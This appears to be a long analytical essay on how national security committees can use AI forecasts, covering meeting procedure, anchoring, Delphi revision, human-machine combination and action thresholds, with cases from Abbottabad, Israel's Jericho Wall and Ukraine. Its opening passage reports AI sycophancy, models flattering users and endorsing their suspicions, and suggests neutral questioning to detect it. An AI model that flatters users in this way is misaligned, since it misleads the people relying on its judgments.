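A model can also err by agreeing with its user, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions.

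The problem is wider than one update. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) studied 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. The questions were about personal conduct and quarrels, so the figure can't be applied to intelligence analysis, but analysts and ministers probably share the preference for agreeable answers.

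Suppose an analyst asks, "Could this cargo be part of a nuclear weapons programme?" A sycophantic model might answer "yes" 90% of the time when the cargo is part of one and 60% of the time when it isn't. A "yes" would then multiply the odds by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), raising a 50% probability to 60%. The analyst could easily mistake this weak evidence for a discovery. Nobody has reported how the analyst worded the question about the Chinese ship, so sycophancy is only one possible explanation for that mistake.

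It would be better to ask "What is this cargo most likely to be?" without mentioning the suspicion. The analyst can then ask for the strongest argument that the cargo is innocent and the strongest argument that it isn't, in separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other. If the model's conclusion changes to match the wording of each question, the model is repeating the analyst's suspicion, and the answer should not go into a report.

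The risk grows when senior people use the system themselves. The Cipher Brief looks forward to an ambassador or a commander questioning an AI system in the half hour before a meeting and testing an assumption against other scenarios. The ambassador's questions can reveal to the system what the ambassador hopes to hear, which an analyst might not know. A briefing paper based on such a conversation should therefore include the ambassador's exact questions, and an analyst who has not seen the answers should reword the questions neutrally and ask the system again.

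## Running the meeting when a forecast is on the table

In March 2011 Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA officer leading the hunt put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, though a few said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about even. He ordered a raid anyway, and bin Laden was there.

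The advisers were working without an AI system, and they were judging a present fact rather than forecasting an event. But a committee will have the same trouble when a system's probability is added to its members' own estimates. Unless the chair has a way of handling the spread of estimates, the system only adds one more number to it.

### One number or several

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that Obama had a way to use those estimates. Suppose one adviser says 40%, another says 80%, and the president has no reason to trust either more. This is like drawing a marble from one of two identical-looking urns, chosen at random, one with 40 red marbles in a hundred and the other with 80. The chance of drawing red is 60%. If the president acts as though the probability were lower, he gives more weight to the adviser who said 40%, even though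 he considers both equally credible.

If the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, their average is 69%, well above even odds. A careful chair would then adjust the weights. The 95% came from the person closest to the hunt, who may have been too attached to the evidence. The 40% came from a "Red Team" whose job was to attack the case, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight.

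They suspect that Obama leaned towards caution, as people often do when experts disagree. Caution belongs in the decision about what to do. A president who fears a failed raid can reasonably demand a high probability before sending helicopters. But if he also lowers his estimate of the probability out of the same fear, he counts that fear twice.

*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, argues instead that by "50-50" Obama meant he didn't know whether bin Laden was there and had to decide without knowing, not that the probability was 0.5. That may well be what he meant, although a week after the raid he told a television interviewer that it was "still a 55-45 situation", in a clip that the Florida public radio station WUSF (2014) rebroadcast. Either way, he presumably wouldn't have sent troops into Pakistan on a 5% chance, so he must have had at least a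 rough idea of how likely success was.

A more practical objection is that a single figure hides disagreement. For a choice that leaders must make now, hiding it does little harm, because 69% supports the same decision whether everyone said 69% or the estimates ran from 40% to 95%. But averaging goes badly wrong when the members know different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, yet each of them would have gone higher on hearing the other's news. If the two signs are independent, the first multiplies the odds by about 8.1 and the second by about 12.7:

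odds = (5 ÷ 95) × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4 to 1

probability ≈ 84%

Arms imports and exercises often occur together for innocent reasons, so the right estimate is probably lower than 84%, though still likely to be well above 35%. In the Abbottabad case, Morell thought that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of past experience. His own experience included the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Averaging the estimates was reasonable in that case, but the chair could only know this by asking people what their estimates were based on.

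The spread can also show whether it is worth waiting. Two forecasts may both be 60%, but satellite images due next week will probably move the first to either 95% or 25%, while no information expected soon will move the second by more than a few points. Leaders who can wait a week should do so in the first case and decide now in the second. This is why Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to give one probability and one statement of how far new information might shift it. A committee can follow that advice and act on one figure if it first finds out why its members disagree.

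### A procedure for the meeting

In the example of Country X, the system forecasts whether the president will lose power by 30 November. By the Deputies Committee meeting on 15 May, it has lowered the probability from 20% to 10% because the army's April salaries arrived on time.

Deputies record their own estimates before they see the forecast. A day or two before the meeting, each deputy receives the question, its resolution criteria and the main evidence. Software releases the forecast page once the deputy has entered a probability. Advisers without a vote also enter estimates first, since an estimate isn't a vote and the intelligence adviser's may be the best informed in the room.

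This order is meant to limit anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what share of United Nations members were African. The median answer was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Anchoring affects professionals too. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported in 2006 that German legal professionals who rolled a high total on loaded dice sentenced a fictional shoplifter to about eight months, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one.

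A good system's forecast is much more informative than the spin of a wheel, and a deputy who moves towards it is often right to. The problem arises when deputies see the forecast before writing down their own estimates. If four deputies see 10% and then write down 8%, 10%, 10% and 12%, their estimates largely repeat the forecast and give the chair little independent evidence, much as when several agencies consult the same model. A deputy whose staff have already passed on the figure should say so.

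At the meeting, the forecasting office shows the members' estimates beside the machine forecast and takes two minutes to explain the forecast. The page gives the reasons for the forecast, the system's record on similar questions and the kinds of evidence it had no access to. Having these answers ready is quicker than finding them when members ask. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which experts were offered an imaginary AI assistant and immediately wanted to know more about how it worked.

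Without them, members may ignore the forecast. In experiments on advice, people have typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The forecasters with national security experience in fp21's review were especially ready to disregard an algorithm.

The office should also explain what any range it shows means. "7% to 14%" might mean only that the system's answers fell between those figures when the office ran it twenty times. That measures how consistent the answers are, and consistent answers can all be wrong. The members learn more from how often events happened when the system had given them a probability of around 10%.

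Next, the committee discusses only the large gaps. The State Department's deputy has written 8%, the Treasury's 10% and the intelligence adviser 15%, and these need no discussion. The Pentagon's deputy has written 35%, so the chair asks why. The deputy replies that two colonels in the presidential guard moved their families abroad last week, according to a secret report that the system did not have.

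Ordinary discussion can easily miss a fact that only one person knows. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of students chose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, more than four-fifths of the groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts among the members, fewer than a quarter did, because people mostly talked about what they all already knew. Asking first for the reasons behind an outlying estimate helps to bring out such facts. The chair should speak last, since the others may otherwise adjust to the chair's opinion.

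The members then revise their estimates privately, each adding a line on what changed their mind. The office also reruns the system with the news about the colonels, if it has a version on a secure enough network.

| | Before the discussion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| State | 8% | 15% |
| Treasury | 10% | 15% |
| Intelligence adviser | 15% | 20% |
| Defense | 35% | 30% |
| Members' average | 17% | 20% |
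| Machine forecast | 10% | 18% |

Private revision comes from the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others developed at RAND in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The highest answer was a hundred times the lowest at first, but only about twice the lowest by the end.

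Agreement of that kind doesn't prove accuracy, and nobody could check the answer about bombs. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments whose answers could be checked. Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of their members' first estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general knowledge questions, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, a council would benefit.

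The written reasons matter because people also converge without learning anything. Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2011 that when people could see one another's estimates of facts about Switzerland, their answers drew closer together and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Written reasons help distinguish a deputy who moves from 8% to 15% because of what he learned about the colonels from one who moves because everyone else is higher.

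The committee should base its decision on the rerun forecast of 18%, or on a combination that the office's tests have already shown to be better. It shouldn't use the deputies' average instead, because nobody has scored their forecasts and committees forecast poorly. The deputies' estimates are mainly useful for finding evidence that the system lacked.

The chair now records the dissent. The summary of conclusions states the working figure, the date and time of the forecast, the range of members' estimates, and the name and reasons of anyone whose estimate is still far from the working figure, in this case the Pentagon's deputy at 30%. NSPM-1 already gives deputies three days to object to the minutes, so they can correct a wrong number the same way. A recorded dissent can be the most useful part of the document. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau rightly refused to join the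 judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

The committee argues about the payment to X only after this. If it held both arguments at once, a deputy who wants to withhold the money would have a reason to understate the danger, and one who wants to release it would have a reason to exaggerate it. Separating the arguments also shows what members actually disagree about. By most accounts of the last meeting before the Abbottabad raid, Joe Biden advised waiting, and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, at first preferred an air strike. People who agree on the probability can still disagree about how much risk to take with Pakistan or with the soldiers' lives, which a forecast can't settle.

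All this might take 25 minutes, which is too long for every item on an agenda. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that AI could slow decisions by giving leaders more material to weigh and authenticate. The chair can keep the full procedure for decisions that would change if the probability changed by a plausible amount. A president who decides with five people in a room can use a shorter version. They each write a probability on a card before the briefer reveals the forecast, and the two whose estimates are furthest apart explain their reasoning.

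### Whether people improve a machine's forecast

The case for leaving the deputies' average out of the working figure rests partly on *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The study used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Before anyone knew the results, language models and people compared the projects in pairs and predicted which would raise more. The people were 346 managers, whose answers the researchers pooled, and three investors with MBAs.

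The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The best investor scored 0.45 and the pooled managers 0.19. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Combining its ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, so adding the investor's ranking made the result worse. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap".

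This evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. The researchers merged the finished rankings by formula, so the investor never saw or challenged the model's reasons. With only 30 projects, the fall from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be due to chance. Even the gap between the best model and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063.

The comparison also favours the model because the researchers identified the best one only after the projects had closed. An office choosing in advance could have picked one of Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on common tests of ability but ranked near the bottom here. On a second set of 26 projects, the models' ranking correlated only moderately (0.54) with their ranking on the first. One reason to combine forecasts is to protect against choosing the wrong system.

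Start-up funding also differs from a council's business in ways that mostly favour the council's human forecasters. Everyone in the study read the same short summaries, whereas a deputy may know something beyond the papers, for example about two colonels. Thousands of backers decided each project's outcome, and a model trained on a large amount of human writing may predict crowds better than it predicts one president. The council's own choice can also change the outcome. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their result may not hold with richer information, longer horizons or outcomes that depend on the people judging them. Even with these differences, a deputy who has read only the papers given to the system, and who forecasts less accurately than it does, will probably make its forecast worse.

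Broader evidence supports this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. However, Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future* reports an older study in which human input, such as forecasts from a tournament, made AI predictions 17% to 28% more accurate. Those models were much weaker than today's, and they were given a crowd's combined forecast rather than one official's opinion. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better.

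An office doesn't have to guess which of these results applies to it, because its shadow trial contains the answer. For a simple average of two forecasts:

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (average squared gap between the forecasts ÷ 4)

In the invented trial described earlier, the system scored 0.135 and the analysts 0.145. The mean of those scores is 0.140, so averaging the two forecasts must improve on that by more than 0.005 to beat the system alone. This happens only if the analysts and the system typically differ by more than about 14 percentage points. If they typically differ by 20 points, the averaged forecast scores 0.130 and beats both. If they differ by 10 points, it scores 0.1375, and the office would do slightly better to use the system alone. Slightly weaker forecasters are therefore worth including when their forecasts differ enough from the system's,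 but analysts who have drifted into copying it add nothing.

### What officials expect from AI

Participants will arrive with opinions about AI, and the best recent guide to those opinions is a survey from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners, 87% of whom serve or have served in government. When asked which functions could benefit most from AI, 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning, second to cybersecurity at 78%. Only 2% saw no significant opportunity for the military. In written answers, respondents most often valued AI for processing more material than analysts can read, and some hoped it would warn of threats earlier.

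Respondents were less sure that AI could be trusted. Some called current systems unreliable and wanted an expert to check every output. One thought that AI should have no part in national security decisions. Another wrote that the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. Several complained that the government can't test systems for itself and has to rely on vendors' claims. In the questions about war, 62% listed AI speeding up decisions beyond human command among their top three concerns.

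These figures aren't representative of officials in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the project. Respondents answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before an AI system first won the Metaculus Cup.

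The survey is more useful as a warning to the chair that a committee drawn from its respondents would include some members inclined to accept a forecast and others inclined to dismiss it, neither with much evidence. Respondents can believe that AI will help with early warning without knowing how often a particular system's warnings come true, and they said the government lacks the means to find out. Putting the system's record on the forecast page gives members better evidence to discuss.

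### Other uses of AI in the room

A system can also help a committee by retrieving past discussions, generating objections or role-playing. The CSIS essay proposes adapting a language model to the council's past summaries of conclusions and decision memos, along with new intelligence estimates. Staff could use it to summarise earlier debates, draft questions for departments and suggest options, but it would not replace the experts.

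This is a good idea as a way to remember past deliberations. When the deputies discuss the payment to X, it would help them to learn within a minute that their predecessors considered withholding money from a similar government, and why the Treasury objected. By law, a departing president's council records go to the National Archives, so each new staff starts with little access to this history.

The model would be a poor source of new options, though, because it would tend to produce options like those the interagency process has accepted before. The records it learns from mostly show what departments could agree on, and seldom whether the decision worked. It would also have few records to learn from under an administration that had stopped holding the lower-level meetings that produce summaries. Officials may speak less freely if they expect the model to retrieve their words years later.

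An AI sceptic has the narrower job of arguing against whatever the committee is about to conclude. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that an assistant could break up groupthink by challenging the preferred strategy or raising options that nobody has mentioned. Their workshop participants also saw a danger that members who believe the system knows everything may converge on its view. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Both outcomes are plausible, although these opinions come from a discussion of an imaginary crisis.

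Research on human devil's advocates suggests that an AI sceptic would bring only modest benefits. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, a person playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than someone who really disagreed. Listeners know that the advocate is playing a role, and they will know this about an AI too. The advantage of an AI sceptic is that it costs almost nothing and can object without risking a career.

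In the Abbottabad case, the Red Team produced a deliberately low estimate, which reached the president as one more number in the spread. A sceptic should therefore supply arguments and the evidence that would test them, but no probability. The office should run the sceptic on a different model from the one that made the forecast. It also makes sense to give one member the task of questioning the machine, so that doubting the forecast doesn't look like obstruction.

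The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It could help an analyst find the weak points in a proposal before a meeting. But a leader's speeches and the reports about him may not reveal what he would do under pressure, and the agency has published no test of the chatbot's answers.

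When an AI simulates the president of X, a vivid reply in the president's own style can sound like evidence to the council. Staff who want to use the simulation to predict behaviour can turn its answers into dated questions and score them in a shadow trial, like any other forecast. Until they have done so, nobody should quote a simulated leader in a policy meeting.

George Mason University's National Security Institute went furthest in December 2023, when it had OpenAI's GPT-4, with no special training, play every member of a Deputies Committee. A second committee, made up of people, worked through the same crisis, in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships block the vessels sent to help. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

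In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) report that the human players concentrated on a few large decisions, while GPT-4 produced a long list of recommendations at every turn. These included plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The players said afterwards that they would have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if a member of staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. GPT-4 also ignored some questions and mostly kept to its first priorities, while the human players changed theirs as the crisis developed.

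The exercise can't show which committee decided better, because each committee played only once, the China players were Americans, and the institute did not fully separate them from the human committee's discussions. GPT-4 played more cautiously than the humans, and China prepared to invade Taiwan in GPT-4's game but backed down in the humans' game. Models have improved greatly since the exercise.

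The finding about missing options is more convincing, because it depends only on comparing two lists and asking the players what they thought of the difference. It suggests using the system to check for options the members have missed. The members should write their own list first, for the same reason they write their own probabilities first, and then see what the system adds. Jaffer and Jones want later games to include AI as an aid to human players, which would test this use directly.

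### Consensus and the options that never arrive

Longer lists of options are of little use if the committees remove the additions. Jim Thompson, a former director on Obama's and Joe Biden's council staffs, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process* that departments can in effect veto proposals that threaten their interests, so each level of committee narrows the choice. Options that would hurt the Pentagon's budget or upset the State Department's diplomacy quietly disappear, and the president sees slight variations on existing policy. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, similarly wrote that presenting only the cabinet's consensus does a president "a disservice".

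This is the view of two experienced insiders, and neither counts the good options that were lost. Some proposals disappear because they are bad, and Thompson acknowledges that consensus is valuable when the departments have to carry out the result. The complaint may hardly apply in a White House where a few people decide without the lower committees. But it seems right where proposals pass through every level of committee, since a department can block an idea among assistant secretaries more easily than it can oppose it in front of the president.

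Machine forecasts could help keep unpopular options under consideration. Suppose a member of the council staff suggests paying X's soldiers directly through an international agency, and the State Department objects that the president of X would fall anyway. Without a forecast, that objection may end the discussion. If the office estimates that he has a 9% chance of falling under this option and a 14% chance under the one the departments prefer, the staff member has grounds for sending the proposal to the deputies. Departments will find it harder to bargain over a probability produced by someone outside them than over the wording of an options paper.

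The same forecasts could also give departments a new way to block proposals. A department that dislikes a proposal can point to its low probability of success, even if the potential benefit justifies the attempt. It can also press for a question on which its own preferred option is bound to do well. The comparison may leave out benefits that are hard to turn into a forecasting question with a set date, such as an ally's trust ten years from now. Forecasts about options are conditional on choosing them, and AI systems have been weakest at conditional forecasts, so small differences, such as 9% versus 14%, deserve little weight. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the department that owns the system may gain influence over the others, and that the best-funded department, probably the Pentagon, is likely to own the most capable system.

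The effect depends largely on when the office makes the forecasts. If it waits until the departments have agreed on two options, the forecasts will make a choice that bargaining has already narrowed look scientific. The office should forecast every option in the first draft, before the assistant secretaries meet. Thompson wants a rule that several distinct options must reach the president even without the departments' unanimous support. A one-page annex could support that rule by listing each option that a committee removed, its forecast, which department objected, and why. The president may still prefer the consensus, but would know which options had been dropped to reach it.

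## Deciding in advance what a forecast will trigger

The deputies can agree that the president of country X has an 18% chance of losing power and then do nothing about it. Governments often fail to act on warnings, even good ones. One remedy is for officials to agree on a trigger beforehand, so that when a forecast reaches a set level, a named person takes a particular step or calls a meeting to decide on one. Setting the level requires simple arithmetic and value judgments, and no forecasting system can make those judgments.

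### Why warnings go unanswered

In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts attributed the major failures of attack warning mainly to leaders' psychology, and less to analysts missing relevant data. He considers intelligence failure inseparable from policy failure because authorities often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. His book *Surprise Attack* describes the same disbelief before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars.

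Acting on a warning can also mean giving up a policy. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, American agencies clearly warned of the Tet Offensive, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The presidents at the time were pursuing other policies, some of which conflicted with the warnings.

These examples all come from wars that happened. Nobody has compiled a matching list of warnings that leaders ignored without harm, and it would probably be much longer, because most warnings of rare events are false. The examples are therefore not a reason to act on every warning, though they do suggest that governments lack a good way to choose which ones to act on.

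Betts doubted that reorganisation would help. He thought remedies such as devil's advocates and worst-case analysis either take more time than leaders have or create new problems, and that reforms decay. Triggers could decay too, but they leave leaders less to work out during a crisis because officials have done much of the thinking earlier.

### Israel and the Jericho Wall plan

Israeli intelligence had Hamas's plan for the attack of 7 October 2023 long before Hamas carried it out and killed about 1,200 people. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, a pan-Arab newspaper, reports that Israel first received information about a plan to break through the army's Gaza Division in 2016 and 2017. The army issued planning guidance on the threat in 2018, but no significant operational work followed.

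In May 2022 Israeli military intelligence obtained a detailed, roughly 40-page version of Hamas's attack plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall. *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago* (Bergman and Goldman, The New York Times) reports that the plan described a rocket barrage, drones to disable cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. Hamas did all of this on 7 October 2023. The plan gave no date, and Israeli experts thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities.

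Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that the army's Operations Directorate then discussed the plan twice in 2022 and, having received no new intelligence, took no further measures. That November, a Southern Command summary of roughly 60 pages devoted one page to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". The command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack had several dozen gunmen crossing at six to eight points. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he learned of the plan only after the war began.

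In July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had held a day-long exercise resembling the plan. In an email quoted by The Washington Times (2023), she wrote, "It is a plan designed to start a war." A colonel in the Gaza Division dismissed her concerns. In September the army set up red teams to question its assumptions about Hamas. They largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas did not want escalation, and their further conclusions were due in November.

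The colonel had some reason for his doubts. Armed groups write many plans they never use, and according to DW, Hamas had considered carrying out this one in May 2021 but didn't. The army's mistake was to treat the plan as something it had to believe or disbelieve. It doesn't seem to have asked which precautions a small chance of such an attack would justify.

Suppose the army had agreed in 2022 that a rehearsal of the plan would send extra companies to the border for a month and require a briefing for the chief of staff. The July exercise would have triggered both steps without the analyst having to persuade anyone that an invasion was likely. The extra companies would probably have gone home in August unless new evidence renewed the order, but Halevi would have known about the plan. Officials privately told Bergman and Goldman that significant reinforcements could have blunted the attack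 or possibly prevented it. Simpler precautions were also missing. Ynetnews' *IDF probe* reports that troops at the Paga outpost, in an area where 18 soldiers and commanders died, had not trained adequately for a large raid.

Much of this account comes from leaks and testimony. A committee led by Roni Numa, a retired general, is examining the army's handling of the plan, but its mandate excludes political leaders. Oren Solomon, a former military investigator, complained in a radio interview reported by Srugim (2026), an Israeli news site, that the committee had published nothing in ten months. In an investigation for Ynet, Ronen Bergman and Yuval Rubovitch (2026) maintain that the plan reached Benjamin Netanyahu, contrary to a 55-page account that he published.

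Better technology might not have helped. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Numa criticises units that relied on speech-to-text software instead of Arabic specialists. The army had too few people who could interpret the material and no rule for acting on it.

### Washington before the invasion of Ukraine

American officials handled the warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine differently. In autumn 2021 the White House received intelligence that Russia was planning a full-scale attack. In the oral history *'Something Was Badly Wrong'*, Eric Green, the National Security Council's senior director for Russia, recalls being struck by the agencies' "confidence and clarity".

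In November 2021 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, asked Alexander Bick, the National Security Council's director for strategic planning, to lead a "Tiger Team". Hot Air's *Inside the White House preparations for a Russian invasion* (2022), which excerpts a Washington Post story, lists the participants as the Defense, State, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security departments and the US aid agency. Intelligence officials worked out what Russia might do, from seizing part of Ukraine to replacing its government.

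Nakashima and Parker reported in the Post that the team held two tabletop exercises lasting several hours, one of them with cabinet officials. The team also wrote a playbook of possible responses for the first two weeks of an invasion. Its members could plan their response to an attack without first agreeing that Vladimir Putin would launch one.

*War in Ukraine* (Hoffman, 2025) reviews a chapter that Bick later wrote about the team. The council's staff had learned from poor planning before the withdrawal from Kabul that summer, and the team worked on the problem full time. Bick says it developed ideas that "otherwise would have languished" while agency leaders dealt with more immediate demands. An ordinary committee has to divide its time between an invasion that might come in three months and the events of the day.

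The administration also declassified and published intelligence to discredit Russian pretexts for war, sometimes before Russia had used them (Gurantz, 2024). According to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), intelligence officials called the breadth and speed of their information sharing unprecedented. Many observers believe the releases helped to win and keep allied support. Bick told the Wilson Center that the response would have been much harder, "if not impossible", without the preparation, though he is judging his own work.

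None of this stopped the invasion, and the government misjudged what would follow. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes analysts' estimates of Russian and Ukrainian military strength as "wildly at variance with reality". Ukraine held out, and the playbook, which covered only the first two weeks, could not settle how to arm it through a long war. Kori Schake, an analyst whose criticism Hoffman summarises, argues that Washington supplied weapons months or even years after they would have been most useful.

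Washington's warning was right about the attack but wrong about its course, so it is hard to classify. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. The Americans also had an easier task than the Israelis. Russia assembled an army that satellites could photograph, and the Americans could plan without abandoning a policy, whereas Israeli officials would have had to question their belief that they had deterred Hamas. Still, the Tiger Team is a useful precedent for forecasting offices because its preparation began about three months before the war and cost little compared with it.

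### The action threshold

Officials cannot decide what to do from a forecast alone, a criticism *Telling the Future* makes of most published probabilities. They also need to know what a step would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

Suppose a step costs C and would avert a loss L if the event happened. Officials who take the step pay C whether or not the event happens. If they don't take it, they lose L with probability p, which is an average loss of p × L. The step is worth taking when:

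p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If C is $2 million and L is $20 million, the action threshold is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. Many steps work only some of the time. If a step has a chance e of working, it averts an average loss of e × L when the event happens, so the threshold becomes C ÷ (e × L). With the same C and L, a step that works half the time has a threshold of 2 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 20%.

If a government acts at such low probabilities, most of its precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose it faces 100 separate cases, each with a 12% chance of disaster, and has a precaution that always works. Taking it every time costs $200 million and averts 12 disasters, which would have cost $240 million. The government saves $40 million overall, even though the precaution was unnecessary in 88 cases.

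The formula compares acting now with never acting, but officials can often wait. Suppose the forecast is 15%, and new evidence next month has a one-in-four chance of raising it to 45% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 5%. Suppose also that the step would work as well next month and the event won't happen before then. If the forecast rises, officials would spend $2 million on the step. If it falls, they would not act and would accept an average loss of $1 million. Waiting would therefore cost $1.25 million on average, compared with $2 million for acting now.

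If the delay halves the step's chance of working, the bad case costs an average of $6.5 million:

cost of waiting = 0.25 × 6.5 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ $2.4 million

Officials should act at once when waiting could leave too little time to complete a step. If an evacuation takes 30 days, for example, families who start packing when the shooting begins may not get out. The trigger for such a step has to come early enough to finish it.

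Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of precise numbers. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted and people reviewed, advises planners to prepare for plausible and serious scenarios instead of optimising around a single probability. They point out that defence planners develop options without waiting for agreement on the odds. They still want concrete, observable triggers for reassessing a plan.

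That advice is compatible with thresholds if officials treat them as approximate. When the loss in the example could be anywhere from $10 million to $40 million, the threshold for a step that always works lies between 5% and 20%. The deputies should still take the step if the forecast is 30% and decline it if the forecast is 2%. At 12%, the decision is close, and they should spend their time estimating the size of the loss.

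### Who decides what a loss is worth

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay separate prediction from judgement. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they say a decision needs data, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that cheaper machine prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable.

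In the formula, p is a prediction, but C and L contain value judgements. C includes the price of a charter flight, which accountants can estimate, and the harm from offending X's government, which depends on how much Washington values the relationship. L, the loss from violence in the capital, depends on whose lives officials count, and how heavily.

Two deputies might both accept a forecast of 12% and agree that a step costs $2 million. One counts only the harm to American staff and estimates the loss at $10 million, so the threshold for acting is 20%. The other also counts harm to the embassy's local employees and estimates the loss at $40 million, so the threshold is 5%. They will disagree about whether to act however accurate the forecast is, so someone with political authority has to decide whether to count the harm to local employees.

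Officials may find it distasteful or difficult to put a price on such losses. The office can instead ask for the lowest probability at which they would take the step, and infer the value from that. An official who would bring families home at 15% is treating the avoidable harm as about seven times the cost. The office can then compare this threshold with the official's others. If the same official would wait for 40% before strengthening the embassy gate, which costs a tenth as much and gives similar protection, one of the two thresholds probably needs to change.

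A language model could supply C and L in seconds, but its figures would reflect a judgment about whose losses matter, and busy deputies might accept them as technical inputs. The model can list the consequences of each step and look up prices, but the deputies should set the values and sign them.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect judgement in war to remain uncertain and controversial. Officials who set thresholds may have different priorities two months later, perhaps for good reasons. This is a strong argument against letting a formula trigger the most serious steps automatically.

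### A ladder for country X

The deputies worry that fighting might reach X's capital. They agree on a series of escalating steps and set a trigger for each, based on the probability that political violence will kill at least 100 people there in the next 60 days. The figures below are invented, and the loss averted already allows for the chance that a step fails.

| Step | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold | Official | Ends unless renewed |
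|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy extra satellite images and assign a second analyst | $0.2m | $10m | 2% | Intelligence officer for the region | After 30 days |
| Update the evacuation plan and reserve aircraft | $1m | $20m | 5% | Under secretary of state for management | After 60 days |
| Bring home the families of embassy staff | $6m | $40m | 15% | Secretary of state | After 90 days |
| Send a rescue force to a neighbouring country | $30m | $120m | 25% | Secretary of defense | After 30 days |
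| Freeze the assets of commanders threatening the capital | $100m | $250m | 40% | President, advised by the Treasury | After 180 days |

At a forecast of 9%, the government would be watching X more closely and would have aircraft on reserve, but the families would still be in X. The threshold for the sanctions is the least certain, because sanctions avert a loss only if the commanders care about their money. This ladder leaves out steps that use force, because they need stricter rules.

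The 60-day window moves forward each day. With a fixed deadline, such as 30 June, the probability would tend to fall as June passed because less time remained. The government might then cancel its precautions even though the danger on any given day had not changed. The window also has to be longer than the slowest step takes, and 60 days leaves a month to spare for a 30-day evacuation.

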